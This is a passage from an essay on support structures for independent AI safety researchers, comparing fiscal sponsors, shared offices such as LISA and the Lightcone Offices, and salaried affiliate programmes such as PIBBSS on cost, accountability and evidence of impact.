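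The closure was orderly. Strode's *Dissolution Update For Collectives* (2024) assured projects a week later that their money was safe and their online balances were accurate. Even so, Acuay and Westdijk's *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (2024) acknowledged that many projects had had to shut down, while many others had found new sponsors or become charities themselves. The board gave no numbers, and some of the projects that stopped might have been close to stopping anyway.

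Projects with other sponsors have also lost their money. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia ended its sponsorship programme on 31 December 2025. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* reported that 24 active projects had lost a total of $426,081, though a campaign by the projects counted 62 organisations and $719,812 in losses. A review of the accounts found that the federation hadn't tracked how it paid out the money it took in for its projects, so projects with money had been covering the shortfalls of others. One youth organisation with a budget of about $800,000 closed permanently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a proposal for a relief fund that would repay projects in full or in proportion to their losses, but the federation's chief executive couldn't say when the money might arrive.

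The proposal copied one from San Francisco. The Parks Alliance there, which sponsored roughly 90 neighbourhood groups, had closed in June 2025 amid accusations that it had mismanaged at least $3.8 million, according to The Potrero View. The city's port director told a hearing that nobody had informed the port of the crisis, Mission Local (2025) reported. Staff can also suffer before a sponsor closes. KQED reported that an arts project in Oakland accused its sponsor of misappropriating the project's budget and leaving the project's staff without pay and then without health insurance.

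These are the cases that made the news, so they don't show how often sponsors fail. WHYY described such failures as infrequent. But the cases do show the limits of an online balance like the one Ashgro provides, which shows what the sponsor owes the project but not whether the sponsor has the cash. A researcher has reason to ask whether the sponsor keeps projects' money separate from its own running costs, and whether an outside auditor checks. Under Model C, a researcher who has already received a grant is less exposed, because only the money still with the sponsor is at risk.

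AI safety has had a milder version of the problem. The Meridian Institute administered the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million for research, until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members had helped pay for the fund, then took over its management, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. A researcher with one grant and one sponsor has no such body to step in, and would do well to ask before signing which other charity could take on the project and how much notice the sponsor must give.

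## Shared offices

A shared office provides desks, meals and company for researchers who have different funders or employers. It doesn't change their pay or legal status, whereas a fiscal sponsor gives an independent researcher an employer on paper but nobody to discuss the work with. An ordinary coworking space rents to anyone who can pay, but an AI safety office selects its members, so they will probably understand each other's research.

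### What a desk supplies

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that opened an office of this kind in September 2023. In a post introducing it, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote that residents can help one another in small ways, such as setting up a piece of machine learning software or spending ten minutes looking for holes in a new idea. Residents can ask whoever is at lunch. A researcher at home could ask for the same help by email, but would have to decide whom to ask and whether the question was worth a stranger's time, and newcomers, as Hobbhahn noticed, are often afraid to approach established people.

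LISA also hosts talks, and its early speakers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Sohaib Imran, a Lancaster University researcher who works from the office, valued the lunchtime talks partly because they were a friendly setting for meeting senior people.

Part of the benefit of a shared office is routine. Before joining the London office, Hoagy Cunningham was living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and working in the British Library. Cunningham could get through a day's work there, but hardly spoke to anyone and could easily spend weeks going in circles.

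A shared office supplies a workplace, colleagues and some feedback, but not management. None of those colleagues has the job of asking whether a researcher's plan for the month makes sense. Ben Pace, who helped run an office in Berkeley, wrote that someone who offers office space has mostly committed to providing a basic resource and then getting out of people's way.

Accountability is a less clear case. Imran reported that working around colleagues maintains "a helpful illusion of accountability", which is a good description. Colleagues may notice that someone has stopped coming in or has been stuck on the same problem for months, and the thought of being noticed may be enough to get a person to their desk, but colleagues can't do anything about it. The people who run the office can, because they control the desks. LISA's *Membership overview* lets it withdraw anyone's membership at its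 complete discretion, and Fox and colleagues promised routine evaluations of residents' impact to check that LISA was still the best place to support their work. If residents actually lost their desks because of these evaluations, they would be accountable in much the same way as someone applying to renew a grant. The fortnightly meetings and three-monthly progress reports in the same plan were only for holders of proposed research fellowships, so LISA evidently saw supervision as an addition to office membership rather than part of it.

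### The Lightcone Offices

The most detailed public account of an AI safety office is Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), which consists mainly of messages the two had written to members to explain the decision to close. Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone opened the offices in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed them on 24 March 2023. They were for people working to prevent human extinction and for members of the overlapping effective altruist and rationalist communities, from which much of the alignment field grew.

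Habryka and Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in all, including guests and people who came to parties. A later comment from the Lightcone team put the number with more or less permanent access at at least 100. Three organisations had their main office there: the alignment research group FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured. The table lists the costs that Habryka and Pace gave, with the yearly figure for staff time converted to a monthly one.

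| | Per month | Over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $630,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $90,000 |
| Lightcone staff time | $6,250 | $112,500 |
| Total | $116,250 | $2,092,500 |

In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one reader added up the same figures and got about $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year. The reader counted the $75,000 for staff time as a monthly cost, but Habryka and Pace gave it as a yearly one. The correct yearly total is about $1.4 million.

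Even so, the monthly figures understate what Lightcone spent. In another discussion of the closure, a team member said that the offices had occupied two floors for five or six months, which doubled the rent, and guessed that the whole project had cost nearer $3 million. This is plausible. The second floor would have added about $385,000 in rent and, if the food bill doubled too, about $190,000 in food. The same person roughly estimated that furniture cost around $136,000. The offices were also open for a month or two longer than the 18 months in the table, which adds perhaps $175,000. These additions bring the total to $2.98 million.

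Dividing $3 million by 500 to 600 users gives $5,000 to $6,000 each, but this counts someone who came to one party the same as someone who worked there every day. For 100 people with permanent access, the cost was about $1,160 a month each at the posted rates, or $14,000 a year, and about $18,500 a year at the higher total. People with access may not have come in often. If only 30 worked there full-time, as one commenter assumed, the posted costs come to $46,500 a year each, which is more than the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. Lightcone started in a WeWork to find out quickly whether anyone wanted an office, then stayed for about a year while looking for somewhere permanent. Habryka and Pace thought the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be.

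The same commenter argued that the money would have done more good elsewhere. If the office made 30 people one third more productive, it added ten months of work every month. For $185,000 a month, the commenter thought, a funder could instead give 50 people in Europe a salary, lodging and a desk. Correcting the monthly cost reduces the 50 to about 31, which would still provide three times as much work as the office added. But if 100 people worked in the office full-time, the same productivity gain would add 33 months of work, slightly more than the alternative. The comparison depends almost entirely on how many people used the office regularly and on the one-third gain, which the commenter had made up for the sake of argument.

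Pace had a different objection to the comparison. He thought it was easy to find 50 people who would take free money and much harder to get them to do specific, difficult research. He added that free offices like Lightcone's were worthwhile only where teams were already working on good projects. He thought cost had little to do with the closure and expected that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, would have kept paying.

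### Why Lightcone closed them

Habryka's main reason was that he had lost trust in the community the office served. He had assumed that effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them all work faster would do good. By October 2022 he suspected much of the effort to expand the alignment field was making things worse. He thought talk about the dangers of AI had got people excited about building it, and that alignment ideas and the community around them had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A month later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. Its founder was a prominent effective altruist, and its charitable fund had paid for some of Lightcone's work. Pace shared many of these doubts and disliked the growing number of people who seemed to have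 joined the community for a career.

Someone who fears that a shared office is speeding up the wrong people must think that it speeds up their work, so this reasoning is not evidence that shared offices fail to help researchers. A reader who trusts the alignment field more than Habryka did in early 2023 could accept everything he observed and still want to open an office.

Pace thought that few new projects had come from collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. He wrote that members did little to invest in one another. He wasn't sure why, but suspected that part of the reason was that an office leaves out other parts of people's lives, such as socialising. He named a few exceptions: one member gave talks on mathematics, John Wentworth ran exercises in looking at problems through new conceptual frames, and the teams working on shard theory,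 an account of how values form during training, collaborated ambitiously.

These remarks count against the hope that putting clever people in one building will make them start working together. Pace was well placed to notice new collaborations and had every reason to want them. But he didn't count them, and he had hoped for something few employers achieve, a common spirit strong enough that people would write songs and stories about the place. He may also have missed some of what went on, since he found that keeping track of how the office was working took at least a day a week on site. Before announcing the closure, he interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other members for about 45 minutes each, and heard about several good effects he hadn't known of. Members can also help each other a great deal without starting a joint project, for example through a ten-minute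 criticism that persuades someone to drop a bad idea, which an organiser would have no way to see.

Pace and Habryka were both unhappy with how they had chosen members. They admitted people whose work they respected, and also people in good standing in the wider community, for example because a major funder supported them or many people read their research. They turned away people who had broken important norms, and some whom other members would find off-putting. Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his decisions for the last year, although it increasingly favoured people who had, to his knowledge, done no great work. Habryka had felt strong pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people, and later thought that giving in to it was probably a terrible mistake.

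A reader asked why Lightcone hadn't filtered out the people it distrusted. Lightcone answered that the office existed to support a whole community, and that it couldn't decide by itself who belonged. The organisers chose to avoid some parts of that community, but they also made a point of welcoming people from poorly connected countries and fields, even when they weren't excited about the individuals. An office meant to help its members do better research wouldn't have this problem, since it could admit people on the quality of their work.

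Other replies were more favourable. One researcher had used the office during a summer in SERI MATS, the earlier name of the MATS fellowship programme, and thought that being able to talk to many alignment researchers had made learning the field more than three times as fast. But the comparison was with a time when the researcher knew nobody in alignment locally, and the programme also provided mentors and other fellows, so the office may explain only part of the difference. Another commenter understood that the organisations based in the office had raised the money for a new one within a few weeks. They evidently wanted to go on sharing a building, though the money came from the same pool of donors that had paid for the old office, which makes it weaker evidence of demand than if they had spent their own.

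A researcher who had worked there almost from the start advised anyone opening another office to fill it mostly with people who want to understand how agents work. Few members should work on strategy, forecasting or building up the field, the researcher said, because these subjects are easy to talk about and soon take over every conversation. The researcher also recommended charging for desks, even if grants cover most of the cost, because more people want free desks than can have them, so the organisers have to keep turning people away and places go to those with the most status. One respondent strongly disagreed with choosing members by their approach to research, arguing that the field shouldn't lock in a particular way of thinking. Another thought it was fine for a single small office as long as others did things differently.

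Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mostly hosts programmes and events, and followed the advice about money by charging for nearly everything. Someone from Lightcone said that charging had made the social dynamics much less strange and sycophantic. Lighthaven has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. The team still believed in shared physical space, but it wanted to know and approve of the people it supported over the long term.

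### The offices in London and Berkeley

LISA is a more conventional landlord. It had five full-time staff when it advertised for a chief executive in early 2025. Its residents included Apollo Research, the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, and individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. Training programmes such as ARENA and LASR Labs also used the building, as did MATS fellows who stayed in London after their main programme.

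To become a resident, a researcher normally needs a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and what Fox and colleagues call an attitude of humility and curiosity. People who mostly work elsewhere can apply to be visiting members. LISA's directors make the decision with an advisory board of leaders from the resident organisations.

LISA charges £30 a day or £450 a month for any free desk, and £648 a month for a dedicated space, according to its *Hot desk* price list. Lunch and dinner on weekdays cost another £340 a month. A hot desk with meals costs £9,480 a year, or about $12,000 at the exchange rate LISA used in its early budget. For someone living on a $40,000 grant, that is 30% of their income. LISA offers lower rates to some people who can't afford the full price.

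The fees have never been meant to cover all the costs. In an early funding appeal on Manifund, LISA estimated that a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per person. Adding subsidised space for individuals and new organisations would raise the total to $2.28 million, and adding ten research fellowships would raise it to $3.74 million. The basic cost per person is well below Lightcone's $14,000 to $18,500, but it is based on every place being full, and Lightcone's figure includes generous food. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists three grants to LISA totalling about £2.47 million. The largest, £1,268,000, was for general support in March 2025.

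LISA is about to become much larger. La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026) reported in December that the charity had agreed to take six floors of a new building, totalling 82,000 square feet, and expected to move in during 2027. That is enough for several hundred desks at ordinary office densities. Krzysztof Bar, the chief executive, said LISA had outgrown its present space and wanted room for organisations that don't exist yet. With more space, LISA can host a wider range of research and is less likely to turn away good applicants for lack of desks. But people on different floors may rarely meet by chance, which was much of the reason for having an office.

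Berkeley still had shared offices after the Lightcone Offices closed. FAR.AI, formerly FAR, runs FAR.Labs, a coworking office for AI safety organisations and individual researchers. Constellation, which overlapped with the Lightcone Offices, is a larger centre that houses several research groups, as well as visitors on its Visiting Fellowship and Astra programme. Fox and colleagues describe both as counterparts of LISA that support research that universities, companies and governments don't cover. All three combine desks with events and admit people selectively, so the admissions problems Habryka and Pace had could arise at any of them.

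### What London residents report

LISA has published statements from people who have worked in its office. Cunningham's is the most detailed and includes an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

Cunningham began using the office in about April 2023, when it was a workspace for MATS fellows and not yet called LISA. People there were discussing a paper on superposition, the way a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Cunningham thought about the subject alone and with a colleague, then emailed another researcher, who suggested contacting Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had made progress in the same direction but had no time to continue, so Cunningham took over. The work concerned sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's mixed signals into parts that people can interpret. Sharkey became Cunningham's mentor at MATS, they produced an early and well-received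 paper on the method, and Anthropic offered Cunningham a job.

Cunningham guessed that without the office, the chance of getting into MATS would have been perhaps 50%, the research would probably have been much worse, and the job offer would have been unlikely in that round. The alternative was something like another six months of independent research. This estimate is more useful than ordinary praise because it describes a specific alternative short of total failure, in which Cunningham might have got a similar job later.

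It is also hard to tell from this story how much the office contributed. Conversations there got Cunningham interested in superposition, but the introduction to Sharkey came by email, and the mentor came through MATS. Sparse autoencoders were a promising idea that someone else might have taken up that summer. Cunningham could judge some of this from experience, but can't know for sure how the year would have gone in the library.

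Imran, who had struggled with productivity, estimated that working at LISA raised it by nearly 50%. Callum McDougall of ARENA prepared for interviews at Anthropic alongside Cunningham, also received an offer, and was confident that it would not have come without the office and its community. An anonymous MATS fellow said they had never been more productive in any other office, but attributed this partly to circumstances. The fellow also complained that high fees deterred many people, which made the office less valuable to those who did join.

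Cunningham's account is good evidence that conversation in an office can lead a researcher to an important problem. Statements like these can't show how often such help happens, because LISA chose which ones to publish and was unlikely to include a member who got nothing done there. People who left early, or never applied because of the price, are also missing. LISA had a use for the praise, since its appeal on Manifund cited the testimonials as its current evidence that members valued the office. McDougall and Hobbhahn both sat on LISA's advisory board, and Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, was a resident. Hobbhahn may sincerely believe that people are more productive in teams, but his statement and those of LISA's founders can't be counted as independent evidence for it.

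An office can be worth its price even if the gains are smaller than these people thought. Suppose a funder can either pay $12,000 a year for a researcher's desk and meals or spend the same money on more research by someone equally good. The office is the better choice if it raises output by more than 30% for a researcher who costs $40,000 a year, or by more than 12% for one who costs $100,000. If Imran's estimate were twice the true figure, the real gain would be about 25%, which would justify a desk for the $100,000 researcher but not for the $40,000 one.

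Surveying every member, including those who had left, would be much better than relying on selected statements, especially if members named specific mistakes a colleague had caught or collaborators they had met. The results would still depend on members' guesses about what they would have done elsewhere. An office with more good applicants than desks could instead choose among the borderline ones by lot, as a funder could with mentors. Researchers outside AI safety have studied the similar question of what happens when people sit closer together.

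### Conformity, status and jobs at AI companies

Several of Habryka's complaints about the community concerned the effects of gathering many alignment researchers in one place. Many people he talked to had found it hard to think clearly in their social environment, and many of them reported thinking better after leaving Berkeley or keeping their distance from the core of the community. He didn't know whether their work had improved. When a reader asked about the cause, the reply was that the San Francisco Bay Area has a strong but ambiguous status hierarchy, in which people feel they have to adopt certain views and display good judgement to operate at all.

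An office with selective admission can make this worse, because it turns a vague sense of who matters into a list of who has access. Habryka, who ran one of these offices and knew almost everyone, worried about being left out of some inner circle, and thought that Lightcone and Constellation had both contributed to the problem. Researchers with less standing presumably worried more. Someone who wants to keep a desk, and who eats lunch with people who may later review their grant application, has a reason to keep an unpopular opinion to themselves. An independent researcher could lose some flexibility this way even if nobody tells them what to do.

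LISA's founders knew about the risk. Fox and colleagues promised to support a wide variety of agendas and guard against groupthink, and they expected some of the ideas to fail if the range was wide enough. The admissions process works against these good intentions. Leaders of the resident organisations help decide who joins, and they may find it easiest to see merit in work like their own. References from MATS mentors also carry weight. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees, including Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Experienced people in a small field are bound to hold several posts, and they probably make better-informed decisions than outsiders would. But an applicant this group considers misguided can't easily appeal to a different one.

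The best reply to the objection is that most of the pressure to conform comes from outside the office. The commenter who described the Bay Area's hierarchy thought it had become harsher after FTX collapsed, because there was less money and more projects were at risk. A researcher working alone in a village depends on the same few funders, reads the same forum and may be just as anxious to seem sensible. An office may even broaden their views, since LISA's members come from dozens of organisations, whereas an employee of one institute might hear mainly that institute's opinions. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that an office makes independent researchers conform when they otherwise would not.

 

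It is less convincing for someone who left Berkeley in order to think. It also doesn't address status within the office, where colleagues form an impression of a researcher every day, not just at the annual renewal.

Charging for desks helps with status, because people who pay rent owe the organisers less gratitude and the organisers have fewer people to refuse. But it also keeps out people with little money, as the anonymous fellow pointed out. LISA tries to avoid this by offering discounts, but then someone has to decide who deserves one. A funder could avoid this by adding the price of a desk to each grant and letting the researcher decide whether and where to rent one.

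The worry that shared offices benefit AI companies is harder to settle, because the two sides disagree about whether that is a failure. Fox and colleagues listed hires by Anthropic and Google DeepMind as part of LISA's track record and saw helping residents find safety jobs in industry as part of the mission. They also wanted to support agendas that no company pursues. Habryka feared that, unless its leaders could be trusted, Anthropic was only another competitor in the race to build powerful AI. Pace worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would be among those who benefited most from the resources Lightcone put into the community. The new building will be in King's Cross, where, according to La Vie Zine, OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken large offices.

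An office that leads to a job helps a researcher who is independent only because there are too few jobs, but it is less welcome for someone whose agenda no company would pay for. Such a person may join for the conversation and then find that the people at the next desks are practising for interviews, as Cunningham and McDougall did. Even if nobody pressures them, working among people who are about to get a salary and a team constantly reminds them that both are attractive.

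## Affiliate and visiting positions

Some affiliate positions come with a salary and someone whose job is to check on the research's progress, which a shared office doesn't provide. Others offer little more than an institution's name to list on papers, so an applicant can learn almost nothing about what a position provides from its title alone.

### From a title to a desk

The lightest affiliations provide a title and an email address. Jon Wilkins founded the Ronin Institute in 2012, mainly for scholars with no university post. They could list it on their papers, attend its seminars and have it manage their grants. Other affiliations offer more specialised help. IBHRI's *Become a Research Affiliate* offers association with an institution that has federal approval for research on human subjects, which might help someone who runs experiments on volunteers but not a theorist. The title is free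 and comes without an employment contract.

Researchers with this kind of affiliation keep almost all their freedom, because the institute neither funds nor plans their research. For the same reason, it does not manage them and provides very little accountability.

An affiliate title depends on the institution behind it. The Ronin Institute's board decided to close it, and members argued about the closing accounts. In *RI grant funding, summary financials and closing accounts*, Di Maio (2025) asked how to get the authorities to audit the accounts. A successor in California then began accepting members. In November, *updates, site etc* (Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship [General Partnership], 2025), a message on another members' list, congratulated the successor but warned that it was asking for dues while members' legal liabilities were still unclear. By March 2026 the successor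 had an interim council and a code of conduct for its Fellows and Associates (RIIS 2.0, 2026). Scholars can therefore still get a Ronin title, but from a young organisation that is settling its rules.

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship offers full-time AI safety researchers a network and a desk at its Berkeley centre, where they work for three to six months. Constellation describes the fellowship as lightly structured. *Visiting Fellow*, an AI-written summary of the round that closed in October 2025, lists housing, travel costs, weekday meals and a 24-hour workspace as benefits. Constellation calls the fellowship "funded" but doesn't pay visitors directly. They need an existing grant or job, though Constellation helps them look for money if necessary.

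The fellowship's main duty is to come in at least three days a week, which makes sense if the point is to meet the 100 or more researchers and staff in the building. Visitors get colleagues and some feedback but have no manager. The fellowship suits someone like Byrnes, who didn't want to move to another city, better than a job in Berkeley, because visitors can go home after a season. It doesn't help someone who can't leave their family for three months.

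### What PIBBSS offered its affiliates

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has the best-documented salaried affiliate programme in alignment. Nora Ammann and a colleague founded PIBBSS in 2021 to bring ideas from fields such as ecology and neuroscience into AI safety. It began with a three-month summer fellowship. According to its *Retrospective*, PIBBSS took on full-time affiliates from January 2024 because, in the second half of 2023, its staff wanted to concentrate on research directions they believed in themselves.

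Affiliates worked on a personal agenda within the organisation's area of interest. In its call for applications in autumn 2023, PIBBSS offered these terms:

- $5,000 a month for full-time work, with more for exceptional candidates
- a call with a named contact, typically every two weeks
- a research retreat every quarter with other affiliates and alignment researchers
- a written report every quarter on progress and plans
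- a review after six months, with a possible extension to twelve

PIBBSS also offered introductions, money for conferences and computing, and office space for those who wanted it.

With this pay, an affiliate didn't have to apply for grants for at least a few months. At $60,000 a year, it was well below the roughly $90,000 that Wentworth had expected to earn from independent work two years earlier. The calls provided a little management. If each lasted an hour, an affiliate got about 13 hours of a contact's attention in six months, during roughly 1,000 hours of work. PIBBSS asked applicants for strong self-management skills and wanted people who could direct their own research. It therefore tended to choose the people who needed management least, so we can't tell from their results whether a fortnightly call would help someone who had lost direction.

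The retreats provided colleagues and feedback, and attendance was compulsory. An applicant in the San Francisco Bay Area without a valid passport asked whether they would have to travel to Europe. PIBBSS said yes, because about half of the events would be there.

Affiliates were held accountable mainly through the quarterly report. PIBBSS said the report would make affiliates step back and reflect, and would help staff learn what support affiliates needed. It announced no penalty for a disappointing report, and a weak first one would probably lead to advice on the next call. But PIBBSS could decline to extend the position after six months, so a weak second report could end an affiliate's salary and leave them living on savings or looking for a grant again. The call for applications set no standard for the six-month review and described no way to appeal.

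This gave PIBBSS the same power as a funder deciding on a renewal, but with much better information. A grantmaker may know a researcher only from an application and some posts, while an affiliate's contact would have heard about the obstacles as they arose and could tell a hard problem from a lack of effort.

The drawback is that the person who helps an affiliate may also judge their work. According to *New executive team and board* (Ammann, 2024), Lucas Teixeira worked with the affiliates as research manager and collaborator until mid-2024. When Ammann left to join a government research programme, Teixeira took charge of PIBBSS's research. An affiliate who was stuck then had to consider whether telling Teixeira might affect their review. Employees have the same problem with their line managers, but someone with a grant and a separate mentor does not.

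### Simplex and the other results

PIBBSS kept its first group of affiliates small because it was short of money. During selection, it expected to take about four to six and said it would gladly have made at least two more offers. It had five affiliates in April 2024 and six later that year, when it asked for donations on Manifund.

In that appeal, PIBBSS listed five papers among its achievements, but three of them had begun in the summer fellowship. Affiliates Dombrowski and Corlouer began and finished one of the other two, a study of lying in language models, in the first cohort. A workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted their paper.

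Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who had been training rats at Stanford, wrote the other paper with colleagues. It applied computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with what a system has to keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. In a simple example, a machine with three hidden states prints a stream of letters. An ideal observer can't see the states but updates the probability of each one after every letter. Each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for some machines the points the observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and his colleagues predicted that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, would develop the same pattern in its internal activity if it learned to predict the letters. They trained small transformers and found the pattern.

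Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers then founded Simplex, a research organisation, to develop the approach. In the AXRP podcast interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Shai, who had been an affiliate for six months, credited PIBBSS with helping both of them start Simplex. In a remark PIBBSS quoted to donors, he called PIBBSS probably his best research experience so far. According to PIBBSS, Teixeira's engineering help had made Shai's experiments significantly better and faster.

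PIBBSS deserves only part of the credit. Shai had encountered computational mechanics about eight years earlier. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later joined PIBBSS's board, had talked with him about applying it to neural networks and had separately written to Riechers unprompted. The collaboration began before Shai became an affiliate. Riechers had a doctorate in the subject and learned much of the machine learning he needed at MATS. Ammann acknowledged that their ideas were already relatively mature.

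PIBBSS's clearest contribution was to give Shai a salary and practical help between his university post and his own organisation, which is useful support for an intermediate structure to provide. Without it, he might have won a grant based on the early results and founded Simplex a few months later, or he might have continued his research with rats. By the time Simplex appealed for funding on Manifund, it had received a first donation from another fund. By August 2025 it was a grantee of the Astera Institute (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*).

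Another affiliate, Fernando Rosas, was a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 journal articles. He credited a PIBBSS retreat with changing his view of AI safety, which he had thought was brute-force engineering and vague talk about policy. This is a good result for an organisation that wants to attract senior scientists, but it is weak evidence about people who work alone, since he already had colleagues and an academic post.

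All these results come from PIBBSS, which was asking for a budget of $3 million, or from people it had helped. There was no comparison group, and selection was strict. In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), operations director Dušan Nešić said that PIBBSS chose affiliates for a proven record of excellent research, mostly by word of mouth and with very few public rounds. Some were former fellows, whose work its staff already knew. People chosen this way would probably have produced good papers on an ordinary grant.

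In its first round, PIBBSS wanted at least two applicants it couldn't afford to take. They were probably similar to the people it did take, so PIBBSS could fairly easily have made a rough comparison by following both groups for a year or two. Two people are too few to settle anything, but a programme that tracked such applicants over several rounds would gradually learn how much difference it made.

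Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 and praised its record of recruiting experienced academics. Though better placed than most donors to judge the program, he said he didn't really know how to evaluate such speculative research and preferred to defer to experts. He also hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants, and urged it to publish its methods.

### What an affiliate costs

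At launch, each additional affiliate cost PIBBSS $35,000 for six months, of which $30,000 was salary and $5,000 was for travel and other expenses. The $5,000 is 17% of the salary, slightly more than the 14% at which Rethink Priorities' fee for sponsored projects typically starts. But the $35,000 seems to exclude most of the cost of staff support, since PIBBSS already had the staff to support more affiliates and mainly lacked money for salaries and travel.

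By the time of the Manifund appeal, the estimated cost of an affiliate had risen to about $50,000, which PIBBSS thought might be too high. At that price, an affiliate costs a donor more than the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant to someone working alone.

### How the programme changed

Ammann wasn't entirely happy with the research PIBBSS had produced in its first two years, most of which came before the affiliate programme. In the discussion of Kidd's donation, she said she had seen many intriguing theories that never led to anything useful, because nothing forced people to turn their abstract ideas into testable predictions. She wanted PIBBSS to develop promising but immature ideas until they could attract support elsewhere, and gave Shai's work as an example.

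Teixeira also favoured testing ideas quickly on existing AI systems, and said the first group of affiliates reflected this approach most strongly. In summer 2024 PIBBSS hired three researchers to help set the affiliate programme's technical directions and priorities and to start looking for candidates. Affiliates still had their own agendas, but PIBBSS was becoming more selective about which ones it wanted. Kidd worried that it was moving towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and would stop supporting strange ideas. Teixeira replied that PIBBSS still focused mainly on new conceptual approaches.

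As of January 2025, PIBBSS planned to use small unrestricted donations to add summer fellows before adding affiliates or other technical staff. It estimated that $150,000 would pay for three affiliates for six months each or five fellows for three months each, which works out to 18 months of research from the affiliates or 15 from the fellows. PIBBSS evidently thought that bringing more people into the field was worth the three fewer months of research.

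The organisation later renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). In February 2026 its home page still listed the affiliate programme, but by March PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* carried a notice that it was "not actively enrolling new affiliates". People could leave a general application in case the programme expanded. The pay had risen to between $6,000 and $10,000 a month, and the retreats and the six-month review remained. Applicants no longer needed experience in AI safety, and the published terms no longer included the quarterly report. If PrincInt did drop the report, the review became the only formal check on an affiliate's work.

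PrincInt gave no reason for the pause, and it doesn't seem to have published an assessment of the programme, which it had launched as an experiment. Some affiliates may have stayed, since PrincInt advertised in early 2026 for a director to supervise both fellows and affiliates. Most of its new places were for other kinds of researcher, including scientists and engineers for its own interpretability division and two-year postdocs with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. PrincInt's *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* announced a second yearly cohort, in Cape Town from November 2026. PrincInt seems to have found short fellowships and ordinary jobs more useful than affiliate positions.

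Other people in the field still want something similar. Kidd argued in 2024 that researchers who connect new theory with experiments need 12 to 24 months to develop, and that the ten-week MATS programme was poorly suited to training them. In August 2026 MATS launched a Residency that supports people for 6 to 24 months while they pursue an ambitious research agenda. It is too new to have results.

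### The fellowships planned in London

LISA planned a closely related position for its London office. Fox and colleagues proposed annual research fellowships for people who had already done high-impact AI safety research, for example at MATS or during a doctorate. Fellows would meet LISA's research director every two weeks for criticism and mentoring and report their progress every three months.

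LISA's timetable is almost identical to PIBBSS's, but LISA promised to use the meetings to criticize fellows' work, while a PIBBSS contact offered whatever research or strategic support the affiliate needed. LISA's fellows would also have worked alongside colleagues every day, so they would have depended less on quarterly retreats.

These advantages were expensive. LISA's early budget put each of its ten planned fellowships at $146,000 a year. An affiliate cost PIBBSS about $70,000 a year at launch and $100,000 later. There is no public sign that LISA ever awarded a fellowship, so its plan is evidence of what experienced organisers thought independent researchers lacked, but not of whether providing it works.

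### When an affiliate is really an employee

A salaried affiliate with a supervisor, a report to write and a six-month term can look much like an employee on a short contract. It is better to distinguish the two by who can change the topic, who can end the support and who owns the result than by the words in the agreement. PrincInt's page, for example, called the same payment a stipend in one place and a salary in another.

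| Position | Who can change the topic | Who can end the support | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation visitor | The visitor, subject to their funder or employer | Constellation for the desk and housing, the funder or employer for the pay | Depends on the grant or job |
| PIBBSS affiliate, 2024 | The affiliate, within PIBBSS's area | PIBBSS, at the six-month review | Not specified in the call for applications |
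| PrincInt contract researcher, 2026 | PrincInt | PrincInt | Probably PrincInt |

Affiliates and employees both depend on someone who can end their support. Someone on a six-month contract also has to wait to find out whether the employer will renew it, and a funder can decline to renew a grant.

Who chooses the research topic is a better sign of whether a position is an affiliation or a job. In early 2026 PrincInt advertised temporary posts for researchers and engineers to help it finish papers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It had already chosen the topics, such as new ways to reverse-engineer existing AI systems. Someone in one of these posts might stay no longer than an affiliate, but would be doing PrincInt's research. The Afghan Policy Lab at Princeton has advertised for a paid "nonresident affiliate" who works remotely on policy towards Afghanistan and reports to the lab's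 director. Despite the title, that sounds more like a part-time job than a way to pursue one's own research agenda.

A harder example is an affiliate who joins PIBBSS in January to study what ant colonies can teach us about groups of AI agents. In April the affiliate loses faith in the idea and wants to work on decision theory instead. Both subjects are within PIBBSS's area of interest, and the launch terms didn't require permission to switch. The contact might argue against it, but the affiliate could go ahead. In June, however, PIBBSS would decide whether to grant an extension, and it had come to prefer theories it could test quickly on real AI systems. A cautious affiliate would consider this in April and might keep studying ant colonies.

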